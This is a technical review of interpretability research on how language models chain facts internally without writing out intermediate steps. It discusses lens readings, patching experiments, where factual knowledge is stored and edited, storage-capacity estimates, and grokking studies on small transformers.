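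The logit lens may be better suited to antonyms than to directors, because the first token of a director's name, such as "Martin", is a much vaguer clue than "authentic". It can also miss names until later layers. When Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B questions about US cities, the logit lens first showed the state at the city's name around layer 22 of 34, while the J-lens showed it from about layer 7. The J-lens is less reliable for ordinary words. At layer 4, it ranked words from antonym and translation tasks only about 200th at their own position, and words with many meanings did worst. A study that used the J-lens might therefore sort the same tasks differently.

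### What the embeddings predict

Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model answers directly when one fixed shift leads from a task's inputs to its answers. To test this, they fitted a single vector b for each task on 100 examples:

$$u_{g(f(x))} \approx e_x + b$$

Here $e_x$ is the average embedding of the input's tokens, and $u_{g(f(x))}$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for the answer's first token. For the film task, adding b to the embedding of any title should give a vector close to the one for the right birth year. Cosine similarity on the remaining examples measures the fit.

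The better the shift fitted a task, the less readable the intermediate value was, with an r² of 0.65 across the 12 tasks. The average r² over all the models they tested was 0.66. They interpret this to mean that training has turned "birth year of the director of" into something close to a single relation, and that the model composes two relations only when it has no single relation for the task.

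The correlation is based on few tasks, and several involve arithmetic or vocabulary instead of facts about the world. It also dropped to 0.30 when Khandelwal and Pavlick replaced the logit lens with a version of Patchscopes. They suggest that the logit lens may decode these intermediate values better.

Another problem is that a shift can fit well without linking particular films to particular years. If all the answers have similar vectors, b alone points to roughly the right region whatever the input. This is likely for birth years, which begin with similar digits. One of the paper's controls fits this explanation. The shift for the second hop alone, from director to year, predicted the mechanism fairly well (r² = 0.51), while the shift for the first hop barely predicted it (0.02). The geometry may partly reflect the kind of answer a task has.

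### Patching between tasks

Khandelwal and Pavlick report their causal check in an appendix. They paired tasks that share a first hop but not a second, such as translating a word's antonym into Spanish or into German. They took a vector from the German run for one word, at the point where its antonym was most readable, and inserted it into the Spanish run for another word. If the vector carries the antonym, the model should favour the Spanish translation of the first word's antonym.

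On average, the original answer's score fell by 0.95 and the new Spanish answer's score rose by 0.20. The German answer's score rose by 0.24, so the vector also carried either that finished answer or the instruction to translate into German. For products, where the bridge is a company and the answer is its chief executive or headquarters, the effects were smaller, but they were still larger in examples with a readable company than in those without one.

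That last difference is good support for two mechanisms, but it doesn't cover the clearest direct case, because only one task started from films and there was no other film task to patch from. The test was also biased towards finding no effect in direct examples, because it always inserted the vector at layer 18, at the position where readable intermediate values usually peaked. It would have missed a company represented at another layer or position.

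### Answers that appear first

*Layer-Order Inversion* makes the strongest claim against the sequential account. It follows the Patchscopes procedure of Biran and colleagues on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops and known intermediate facts. For the questions that the model answered correctly, it reports the average layer at which each entity first became readable.

| Model | Hops | First bridge, at the source entity | Answer, at the last token |
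|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J 6B | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J 6B | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J 6B | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

On average, the answer came first only for four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, but individual questions varied a lot. Among Llama's questions where both entities were readable, the answer came first in 37% of those with two hops, 46% with three and 70% with four. Both entities were readable in fewer than half of the two-hop and four-hop questions.

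An answer that appears at layer 4 is very unlikely to come from four lookups in a row. If Llama's vector does contain the answer that early, the model got it some other way. The answer may also be correct by chance, or it may have been produced in the second run, which Patchscopes uses to decode the vector.

The researchers tried to remove chance hits by discarding the 90% of generated texts least similar to the question. On four-hop questions, the answer still came first, but by less than one layer. Its lead shrank to 0.17 layers (5.76 against 5.93) when they ranked the texts across the whole dataset, and was 0.78 layers (5.10 against 5.88) when they ranked them separately for each question.

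Such a filter removes off-topic text but keeps guesses of the right type. If a question asks for a capital, a text about some capital city will resemble it. Looking for a wrong answer of the same type, as Ni and Zou did for bridge entities, would have shown how often such guesses occur.

At the last token of Llama's four-hop questions, all the entities appeared in reverse order, with the answer first, at layer 4.24, and the first bridge entity last, at layer 19.43. Chains often run from the specific to the general, for example from a book to its author, then to a country and a continent, so later entities tend to be more common words. Chance hits on common words would produce the same reversed order.

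*Relation Before Entity* (2026) gives another reason to expect guesses of the right kind. In controlled factual prompts, information at the last token about the relation began to control the output 10 to 16 tested layers before information about the entity did, a gap of 31–44% of the model's depth. Information about the entity was available at the entity's own position from the earliest layers but reached the end of the prompt much later. In a low layer, the last token might therefore indicate that the answer should be a continent, which leaves only a few possible answers.

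Some of the inverted cases may also be shortcuts. A question counted as correct only if the model answered every hop and the whole chain, so missing facts can't explain the results. But the researchers did not remove questions the model could answer from the source entity or the last relation alone. A question answered through a memorised link from source to answer could therefore still count as correct, and that link could make the answer readable early.

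Even a real inversion doesn't show that the model bypassed the bridge. Zahedi and colleagues asked for the capital of the country containing a given city, and at the last token the J-lens read the capital no later than the country in 77% of questions. Swapping the country at the city's name still redirected nearly every answer, although the order of the readings alone would suggest a memorised link between the city and the capital. The new country was added at four times the strength of the old one, which could have overridden such a link. The test therefore can't rule out a direct link, but it does show that the order of readings at the last token doesn't reliably indicate how the model reached its answer.

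### Recall and extraction

*Layer-Order Inversion* replaces the fixed sequence with an account called probabilistic recall-and-extract. It builds on the work of Geva and colleagues, who described how models recall single facts: lower layers gather many attributes of an entity, and attention in higher layers extracts the one needed to answer the question.

The new account adds recall across positions. Each word of the question adds context, so the last token can begin to recall the answer in low layers without waiting for the bridge. The researchers compare this early recall to intuition. Attention can't carry it back to earlier tokens, so it plays no part in finding the bridge, but it can still tip the final choice. Higher layers then extract the answer from whatever the model has recalled at any position. Shortcuts are one of the normal routes in this account, and the overall probability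 of the answer is a sum over routes:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\, P(\text{answer} \mid \pi, x)$$

where x is the question and π is a route, such as the chain through the bridge or direct recall.

To test whether early recall matters, the researchers added noise to the source entity's embedding and saved the resulting activations. They then inserted these activations one at a time into a normal run and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. This reverses the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues.

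In GPT-J, disturbing the low layers at the last few tokens did more damage than disturbing the source entity, and the damage increased with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the same disturbance did much less damage than disturbing the source entity. But the answer came first on average in Llama, not in GPT-J, so the evidence for early answers and the evidence that early activations matter come mostly from different models. The GPT-J result also doesn't show that those activations contain the answer, since they could carry the source entity or a bridge.

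Changing attention in high layers at the last token also had clear effects, which grew with the number of hops. That fits extraction, but it also fits the sequential account, in which attention must bring information to the end of the prompt too. The paper cites an earlier result that may be better evidence for a direct route. Models still answered certain multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first fact.

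The formula describes a transformer only loosely, because it averages over routes as if the model took just one each time. In a single forward pass, every route adds to the same logits. Suppose two possible answers start with equal logits, and the chain and a direct association each raise the right answer's logit by 1. Either route alone gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Averaging the two probabilities still gives 73%, but adding the two logit increases gives 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%.

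### Several weak signals

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found this kind of addition when models recall single facts. They mainly studied Pythia 2.8B, with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Because the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate how much each attention head directly added to each logit, and split that amount by the token the head read from.

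Some heads read mainly from "Colosseum" and raised the scores of words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read from the relation and raised the scores of many country names, regardless of which was correct. A third group did both, and MLP layers at the last token raised the scores of countries in general. Most of these contributions would not have been enough alone to make "Italy" the answer, but all of them raised its score.

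Their toy example is a network that tests for divisibility by 6, though no part of it represents "divisible by 6". One part adds 1 to the score if a number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The number 12 therefore scores 0.5 and passes, while 8 scores −0.5 and fails.

A two-hop question could work in the same way. Some heads might raise the scores of words connected with "Imagine", including Lennon, Ono and Liverpool, while others raise the names of famous spouses. Ono, raised by both groups, would score highest without any lookup of Lennon's wife. Lennon would still be readable in the activations, just as Chughtai and colleagues found heads that raised "basketball" when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan was from.

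Addition without a bridge can't fully explain the answers to the questions used in the swap experiments. If it were the whole mechanism, replacing Lennon with Stevie Wonder inside the model should not produce Wonder's spouse, but the swaps in Claude and Gemma models did produce the answers that matched the new bridge. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* adds evidence from facts newly written into a model. Putting the old entity back in the bridge's place reduced the success rate on two-hop questions from 51–53% to 12–31%.

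The sequential and additive accounts can both be true of the same prompt. In the Dallas graph, the model had to find Texas first, but it could then reach Austin by adding the signals for Texas and for capitals instead of looking up "capital of Texas" as one fact.

Parallel routes also occur when the right answer depends on a date, as with the holder of an office. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found two routes in four open-weight models. In one, the date changes the representation of the subject, and attention heads then read the answer from it. In the other, the last position reads the date directly. The contributions of the two routes add together, and most questions use both. The balance between them varied from question to question in much the same way in every model, so it depends on the question and not just on the model. The date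 is in the prompt, so this isn't a chain of stored facts, but the result makes a mixture of routes seem normal.

### Two hops learned from examples

Prompts that leave the relations unstated don't always lead to direct processing. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) used the same general format with geography. For a prompt such as "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai," the correct answer is "Beijing", and the bridge is the country.

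The researchers looked for attention heads in Gemma 2 27B that carry the country. They took a head's output from a prompt that asked for a calling code, such as one that paired universities with codes, and inserted it at the last token of a prompt that asked for a capital. If the first prompt was about a Swiss university, a head that carried the country should push the model's answer to the second prompt towards Bern rather than the calling code 41.

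Two heads in layer 24 had by far the largest effect. Patching only these two moved the new country's capital into the top ten in at least 73% of cases and into first place in more than 40%. Without the patch, that capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. A fully direct route from city to capital doesn't explain this result, though such a route could operate alongside the heads.

These figures come from prompts with 20 examples. With two examples, the new capital often stayed around 1,000th place after the patch, even though the heads' outputs already differed somewhat by country. The bridge was therefore partly represented with two examples, but it did not yet have much influence on the answer. The much smaller Gemma 2 2B had a weaker and noisier version of the same mechanism.

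Format alone therefore can't explain why Llama 3 3B showed no director in the film task. Model size might explain it, and so might the difference between countries and directors, since a country is the bridge for a great many facts. The two studies also used different methods, and patching whole head outputs works even if the bridge can't be read as a word.

### A missing bridge or an undetected one

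A model can use a value that a lens doesn't show. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test with 11 passages broken into lines of a fixed width. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage, it broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length in some form. Yet the J-lens showed almost no numbers. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the answer. The same swap didn't change the line breaks when the model was just continuing the text.

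The director of *Cape Fear* could be hidden in a similar way. To find out, researchers would need to search the activations for anything that plays the role of a director, not just for Scorsese's name. At each layer and position, they could learn a small set of directions along which to swap activations between two films, then test the swap on films and questions not used in training.

Suppose researchers swap these directions between *Cape Fear* and *Jaws*. If the directions hold the director, the director's birth year should change from Scorsese's 1942 to Steven Spielberg's 1946, and the birthplace should change too, but the film's release year and lead actor should stay the same. If those also change, the directions hold the identity of the film. Swapping the directions between two Scorsese films should change nothing about the director.

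Failing to find such directions would be evidence of a missing bridge only if the same search succeeded on a task where the model is known to use one, such as antonyms. If the search did find them, the researchers would still have to remove them while the model performs the ordinary film task. If the model needs the director, removing them should stop it from giving the director's birth year but not the film's release year. If it can still give both, it represents the director but can answer without that representation.

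## Where are the facts stored, and does chaining need a second copy?

A model that has identified John Lennon in its middle layers can then retrieve Yoko Ono only if a later layer can supply the fact about his spouse. That depends on where the model stores the fact, and researchers use "stored" in at least three senses. They may mean the weights that produce the fact, the activations that carry it during a forward pass, or the places where an edit changes the answer. These places can differ, since an edit may succeed in a layer that contributed nothing to the original answer.

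A model can also store a fact in its weights but be unable to retrieve it or reason from it. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, study a simplified model that learns facts from text and then learns to answer questions. They prove that it can retrieve facts that the question training never revisited, but only if that training covers enough of the ways in which the original text expressed each relation. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which a model can use to infer something further, from "inert" ones, which it can only recall. A model may therefore get both hops right separately without holding the facts in a form it can chain.

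### Neurons as keys and values

The usual answer to where facts are stored is the MLP layers. It owes much to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who write an MLP layer as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Each neuron i has a key $k_i$, which determines the inputs that activate it, and a value $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation $m_i$. If the vector at "Imagine" activates only one neuron, with an activation of 3, the layer adds three times that neuron's value. If that value points towards "Lennon", the layer has looked up the performer.

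The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to examine the 25 training passages that activated each key most. The students found a pattern for every key. In lower layers, the pattern was often a shared last word, such as "substitutes", and in upper layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the word that followed the passage that most activated its key in up to 3.5% of cases, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

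Most of these patterns are not facts about particular entities, and the layers didn't work like a table with one entry per neuron. A typical input activated 10–50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from every neuron's top token. Even so, neurons remain a reasonable unit of study. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes what its title states, which is consistent with Arora and colleagues' success in tracing the Dallas question through neurons.

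### Tracing facts to the middle layers

Meng and colleagues linked this idea to facts with causal tracing, which adds noise to obscure the subject and then restores parts of the model to their original values. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs raised the answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. When they froze the MLP layers at their noisy values, restoring the subject's vector in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring it in higher layers still did. The answer must therefore depend on how the MLP layers in between change that vector.

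"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that middle MLP layers receive a vector identifying the subject and add remembered properties of that subject to it, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact.

To test this, they wrote new facts into a single layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the layer's second weight matrix W as a table of keys and values. The key k\* is the layer's average activation at the subject's last token, and the value v\* is a vector that makes the model give the new answer. The edited matrix is

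$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying this matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs them as little as possible. In one test on GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

The edits show that a middle layer can hold a new fact, but not that it held the old one. The tracing evidence also has a weakness, because Zhang and Nanda found a much smaller peak when they swapped in other real names instead of adding noise.

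### Enrichment, relation and extraction

In their 2023 study of recall, Geva and colleagues followed a fact from the subject to the answer and described three steps.

The model first adds related information to its representation of the subject. The researchers took the 50 tokens that the logit lens ranked highest at the subject's last position and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper-middle layers of GPT-2, close to half did. For "Iron Man", the tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position cut the share of matching tokens by about 88%, while switching off attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

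Next, information about the relation moves to the last position. Blocking attention from the last position to the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35–45%. This effect peaked in lower layers than the effect of blocking attention to the subject.

Finally, attention extracts the answer. In 68% of queries, at least one attention layer's update to the last position had the model's answer as its top token, compared with 31% for MLP layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the attention heads weren't just copying the subject's most prominent attribute.

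For 30% of these extractions in GPT-2, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45 of 48. Part of the model's factual knowledge therefore seems to be stored in attention weights, well above the early MLP layers. The researchers read the links using token embeddings, which only approximate the vectors the heads receive.

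This balance between MLP and attention may not hold in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* repeated the tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar peak in early MLP layers, but in Qwen models, including one trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, early attention layers had the larger effect at the subject's last token. Severing those attention layers had barely changed the result, but blocking their whole output confirmed their role. Another possible reason early attention matters is that it gathers the pieces of a name into one vector, which an MLP layer needs before it can look anything up.

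### Editing somewhere else

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact and edited it with ROME at nine layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise, so going from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

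The traced location barely predicted whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task imitated it, by training the model to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

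Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and some of them happen to do so, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but it implies that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored. Hase and colleagues argue that tracing does show where activations carry a fact, but that this is a different question from where to intervene.

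*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) later found the same problem with attention heads that an earlier method had picked out as the location of truthfulness. Those heads looked special under a simple intervention, but with the best intervention the researchers could find, 16 random heads often worked equally well. Truthfulness is a general tendency and not a single fact, but the same caution applies to using edits as evidence of where facts are stored.

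*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) questions whether ROME edits facts. Edited models did much worse on tests that reversed the edited association or used a synonym than on tests that repeated it. The paper concludes that such edits change word patterns more than knowledge.

### Facts as circuits

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treated a fact as the joint product of attention heads and MLP layers instead of looking for a single location. They used ACDC to search for these "knowledge circuits", mainly in GPT-2 Medium. They zeroed each edge and scored it by how much its removal lowered the log-probability of the right answer.

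They built a circuit for each of 14 kinds of knowledge, ran it alone, and counted it as a success when the right answer was among its top ten predicted tokens. On the examples used to build the circuits, the average success rate was 73% for the circuits and 98% for the full model. On new examples, it was 47% for the circuits and 44% for the full model. Random circuits of the same size scored zero.

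Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuits sometimes beat the full model because they leave out noise from other components. They might also do so by promoting every answer of the right type. For official languages, the success rate rose from 16% to 75%, but a circuit that listed ten common languages would also do well on this measure. Random circuits are also a weak comparison, because deleting most of a model at random will usually break it. The results varied widely, and the circuit for the colour inside a fruit fell from 93% to 13% on new examples.

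For the sentence "The official language of France is", one attention head in layer 14 attends to the relation and promotes words such as "language". Another head in that layer carries information from "France" to the end of the sentence, and its output already contains "French". The MLP in layer 17 combines these signals and makes "French" the top token. Yao and colleagues therefore interpret the second head as extracting the answer, much as Geva and colleagues described, rather than moving information about the country to a position where an MLP looks up its language. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) extends the approach to circuits that change as a model learns.

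This kind of circuit retrieves a fact when the prompt names its subject. A question about the performer of "Imagine" never names Lennon, so the second hop may not be able to use the same components.

### The layer problem

When a prompt contains the words "John Lennon", the early MLP layers can add facts about him at that position. In the "Imagine" question, a representation of Lennon forms only after the first hop, when those layers have already run. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model that stores the performer of "Imagine" in layer 20 and Lennon's spouse in layer 10.

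A second copy of the spouse fact above layer 20 would solve the problem, and the links that Geva and colleagues found in upper attention heads might serve as that copy. The alternative is to let the model use its lower layers again, by writing out the bridge, by back-patching or by sharing weights between layers.

Facts landing in the wrong order of layers by chance can't explain most failures, though. If the model stored one copy of each fact in a random layer, half of all pairs would be in the right order. With two copies of each fact in random layers, the order would be wrong only if both copies of the second fact lay below both copies of the first. That is one of six equally likely arrangements, so the model could chain five pairs in six. Yet Balesni and colleagues saw only chance accuracy on pairs of invented facts, even with the layers in the right order.

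One suspected obstacle to chaining is that a model represents the same entity differently as an output and as an input. When it learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce a vector that leads it to output "Hay". When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it starts from a vector for "Hay" as an input. The two vectors may differ so much that the second lookup cannot use the result of the first. In terms of keys and values, an upper-layer neuron that stores Hay's birthplace helps with chaining only if its key matches the vector for Hay that the lower layers produce.

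*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* measured such a mismatch in an eight-layer transformer trained on symbolic facts. The layer-5 vector for the bridge entity had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the layer-1 vector for the same entity when it appeared as an input, so the two were nearly orthogonal. A second copy of the facts therefore has to be in the right format as well as high enough in the model.

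### Counting the bits

If a model needs two copies of every fact to chain them, it should run out of space sooner than a model that needs one. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) uses this prediction to look for a second copy without examining the model's internals. It builds on an earlier finding that a thoroughly trained transformer can memorise about 2 bits of factual information per parameter.

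The training data described between 1,000 and 250,000 invented people, each with 17 relations to others, such as "mother" and "boss", and four properties, such as city of birth. These facts were assigned at random, so a model couldn't work out one from another. A typical two-hop question asked for the boss of someone's mother. The models had between 250,000 and 15 million parameters, most had four layers, and they trained on ten two-hop questions for every single-hop one.

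There are three simple ways to answer such questions. A model can memorise every two-hop answer separately. It can learn all the facts once and use the same lookup twice, f(f(person, mother), boss). Or it can learn one lookup for the first hop and another for the second, f₂(f₁(person, mother), boss), which means storing the facts twice. Naming one person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so for 1,000 people and 17 relations the three methods need very different amounts of space:

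| Method | Bits needed for the relations | Can answer an unseen two-hop question |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise every answer | 2.9 million | No |
| Two lookups, each with its own copy | 340,000 | Only if each fact has appeared in the same position in other two-hop questions |
| One lookup, used twice | 170,000 | Yes, if it has learned both facts |

To measure how much a model has learned, Johnston and colleagues start with the total information in the data and subtract what the model still gets wrong. For single-hop questions, the content in bits is at least

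$$C = E + |N||A| \cdot \operatorname{mean}(\log_2 p)$$

Here E is the information in the whole dataset, |N| the number of people, |A| the number of relations and properties, and p the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Choosing among 1,000 people takes about 10 bits. A model that assigns the correct person a probability of 1/8 is still missing 3 bits, so it has learned about 7.

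The answer to a two-hop question depends on two lookups, so if a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.25, each lookup is right with a probability of roughly 0.5. Johnston and colleagues used this relationship to convert the two-hop results into single-lookup results. They then calculated the content for each method and checked which one brought the models closest to 2 bits per parameter.

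Without chain of thought, the method with two copies fitted best. Models too small for their dataset learned little beyond guessing. Larger ones came close to the limit of 2 bits, then levelled off as they ran out of facts to learn. If these models had needed only one copy, they should have been able to learn about twice as many facts.

With chain of thought, the models learned more than they could have by storing each fact twice, and approached the limit for storing each fact once. This makes sense because writing out the bridge entity lets the second hop use the same lookup as the first.

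The estimate of two copies per fact is uncertain. In single-hop tests with the same settings, the models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter rather than 2. If 1.6 is their true limit, the two-hop results imply closer to 1.6 copies of each fact. The two lookups may share some storage, or the method may be imprecise. The conversion from two-hop to single-lookup results is also crude when the model does much better on some questions than on others. Deeper, 12-layer models showed a similar but less consistent pattern.

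### What the models could not transfer

Johnston and colleagues ran a separate test that doesn't depend on counting bits. They kept every fact in the single-hop questions but removed some facts from one position in the two-hop questions. For example, a model might learn who Mary's boss is but get no two-hop questions that use that fact as the second hop.

Without chain of thought, the models failed on every such question. They could answer new questions only when they had seen each fact in the right position in other two-hop questions. This is what we would expect if each hop had its own lookup, and it means that learning a fact as a single hop didn't put it into either lookup. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) similarly found, in another symbolic task, that training on a fact as a first hop didn't help the model use it as a second hop.

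With chain of thought, models always succeeded when a fact had been missing from the second hop, but never when a person had been missing as the starting point of two-hop questions. Results in other cases varied between training runs. One stored copy is therefore not always enough for a model to use a fact everywhere, even when it writes out the steps.

The measurements also distinguished models that chained facts from ones that didn't. When each person had 4 relations instead of 17, some small models memorised two-hop answers one by one. Each of those answers then counted for more in training than a single fact did, and they used up space the models needed for the facts themselves. These models stored far less information than the others and answered no new questions.

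However, linear probes recovered the bridge entity no more easily from the models that seemed to look it up than from those that had memorised the answers. The study did not find the two copies themselves, so the evidence for them comes from how much the models learned and which questions they could answer.

### From small models to large ones

There is good evidence that small transformers trained on random facts need extra storage to chain them, because the capacity measurements and the results on held-out questions agree. It is much harder to say how far this applies to a model like Llama 3.

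Lack of space is unlikely to be the main obstacle to storing a second copy of well-known facts. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits. Picking one entity out of a million takes about 20 bits, so the model could hold 800 million such facts if it stored nothing else. Johnston and colleagues say it is unclear whether real models run into a hard limit on space. A large model may instead lack a second copy because its training rarely made one useful, since ordinary text doesn't contain ten two-hop questions for every fact.

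Balesni and colleagues' experiments with invented facts fit this account fairly well. Llama 3 8B could sometimes chain an invented first fact with an old one from pretraining. Unlike the invented second facts, the old fact may have appeared in enough contexts during pretraining for the model to store it in a form that works as a second hop. But nobody has shown that Llama stores the old fact twice, and a single copy in a suitable layer and format would produce the same result.

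If every hop needs its own lookup, a three-hop question should need a third copy of the facts. *Physics of Language Models* predicts that latent three-hop reasoning will need even larger training runs than latent two-hop reasoning. A looped model might not need the extra copies, and GPT-6 Astra is reportedly looped in part.

Researchers could test the hypothesis in an ordinary large model by finding and disabling the components that supply "Yoko Ono" when a prompt names John Lennon and asks for his spouse. If the model has a separate copy of the fact for chaining, it should fail on that question but still name Ono when asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Researchers would first have to rule out a memorised link from the song to Ono, which would produce the same result.

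## How does training build these circuits, and why do they fail on some facts?

Outsiders can't check whether Llama 3's training text ever linked "Imagine" to Yoko Ono, or how often it used Lennon's marriage as a step towards another fact. Researchers therefore train small transformers from scratch on invented facts. They choose every fact and combination the model sees, so it can't have memorised the answer to a combination they held back. They can also save copies of the model during training and examine how the circuit forms.

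### Long after memorisation

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced the setup that many later studies copy. It uses 2,000 invented entities and 200 relations, and gives each entity 20 random facts, 40,000 in all. If the entities had real names, a fact would be three tokens, such as "Imagine, performer, Lennon", and a two-hop question with its answer would be four, such as "Imagine, performer, spouse, Ono". The model learns to predict the last token of each sequence.

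The two-hop questions in the training data used 95% of the facts (the chained facts). The other 2,000 (the isolated facts) appeared in training only by themselves.

An eight-layer transformer fitted all its training data within about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on held-back combinations of chained facts never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy kept rising and came close to 100% after about 50 times as many steps, or more than a thousand passes through the data. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. On questions that joined two isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps, although the model could recall each fact separately.

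The circuit that emerged has two parts. The lower layers, up to layer 5, find the bridge entity and store it at the position of the first relation. The upper layers combine it with the second relation to produce the answer. The logit lens could decode the bridge entity at layer 5 even before grokking, but replacing the vector there rarely changed the answer. The vector's influence on the answer grew during grokking, so the model learned the second hop late.

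Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much each solution has to store. A model that memorises everything must store 40,000 facts plus about 274,000 two-hop answers. A model that chains must store the facts in its lower layers and a second copy of those used as second hops in its upper layers, at most 80,000 entries in total. Training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the smaller solution. Stronger weight decay and more two-hop questions per fact both sped up grokking. With 18 questions per chained fact, the model reached 96.7% on held-back combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping this ratio fixed made no difference.

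The same account explains why the model fails on isolated facts, since nothing in training rewards storing a copy of them in the upper layers. Results from a second task, comparing two entities by an attribute such as age, support this. There the model did generalise to isolated facts, because it could look up both ages in parallel in the lower layers and didn't need a copy in the upper ones.

### More hops need more data

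In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2 Small on questions with up to four hops, such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" Their larger dataset has 500 people and 20 relations. The table shows the smallest number of training questions they tried that brought accuracy on new questions above 80%.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all questions |
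|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 (the only amount tried) | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

The number of training questions needed grew about tenfold with each hop, while the number of possible questions grew twentyfold. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, 20,000 training questions were enough again. The number needed therefore depends mainly on how many combinations of relations are possible, and much less on the length of the chain.

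The order of the training questions also matters. A model trained first on two-hop questions and then on longer ones needed only 100,000 four-hop questions. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less.

To study the four-hop model, the researchers trained linear probes to identify each person along the chain. The probes could identify all four people only at the last position before the answer. The researchers then replaced the vector at that position with one from a question that differed in one person along the chain. Changing the first person had the largest effect in layer 1, changing the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people had an effect in higher layers. The model was looking up one person after another as it moved up the layers.

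This suggests that longer chains need deeper models, and Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If the attention pattern doesn't depend on which person the question names, then for some sets of relations, a model that answers k-hop questions needs at least this many layers:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here p is the number of bits of precision, d the size of the residual stream and H the number of heads per layer. The bound is far too loose to matter in practice. For a 16-bit model of GPT-2 Small's size, with d = 768 and H = 12, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula requires a second layer only when the chain has more than a million hops. The evidence for a practical depth limit therefore comes from the experiments.

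### The same entity in different questions

In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied how the representation of the bridge changes when a model begins to chain facts. They moved the vector that should hold the bridge from one question into another with different relations, and counted the transfer as a success only if the model's answer applied the receiving question's second relation to the new bridge. The transfer succeeded mainly in the middle layers at the first relation's position, and only after the model had begun to generalise.

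The bridge's readability was a poor predictor of whether these swaps would work. While the model was still memorising, the logit lens already identified the bridge in 92% of cases where the first hop was a chained fact.

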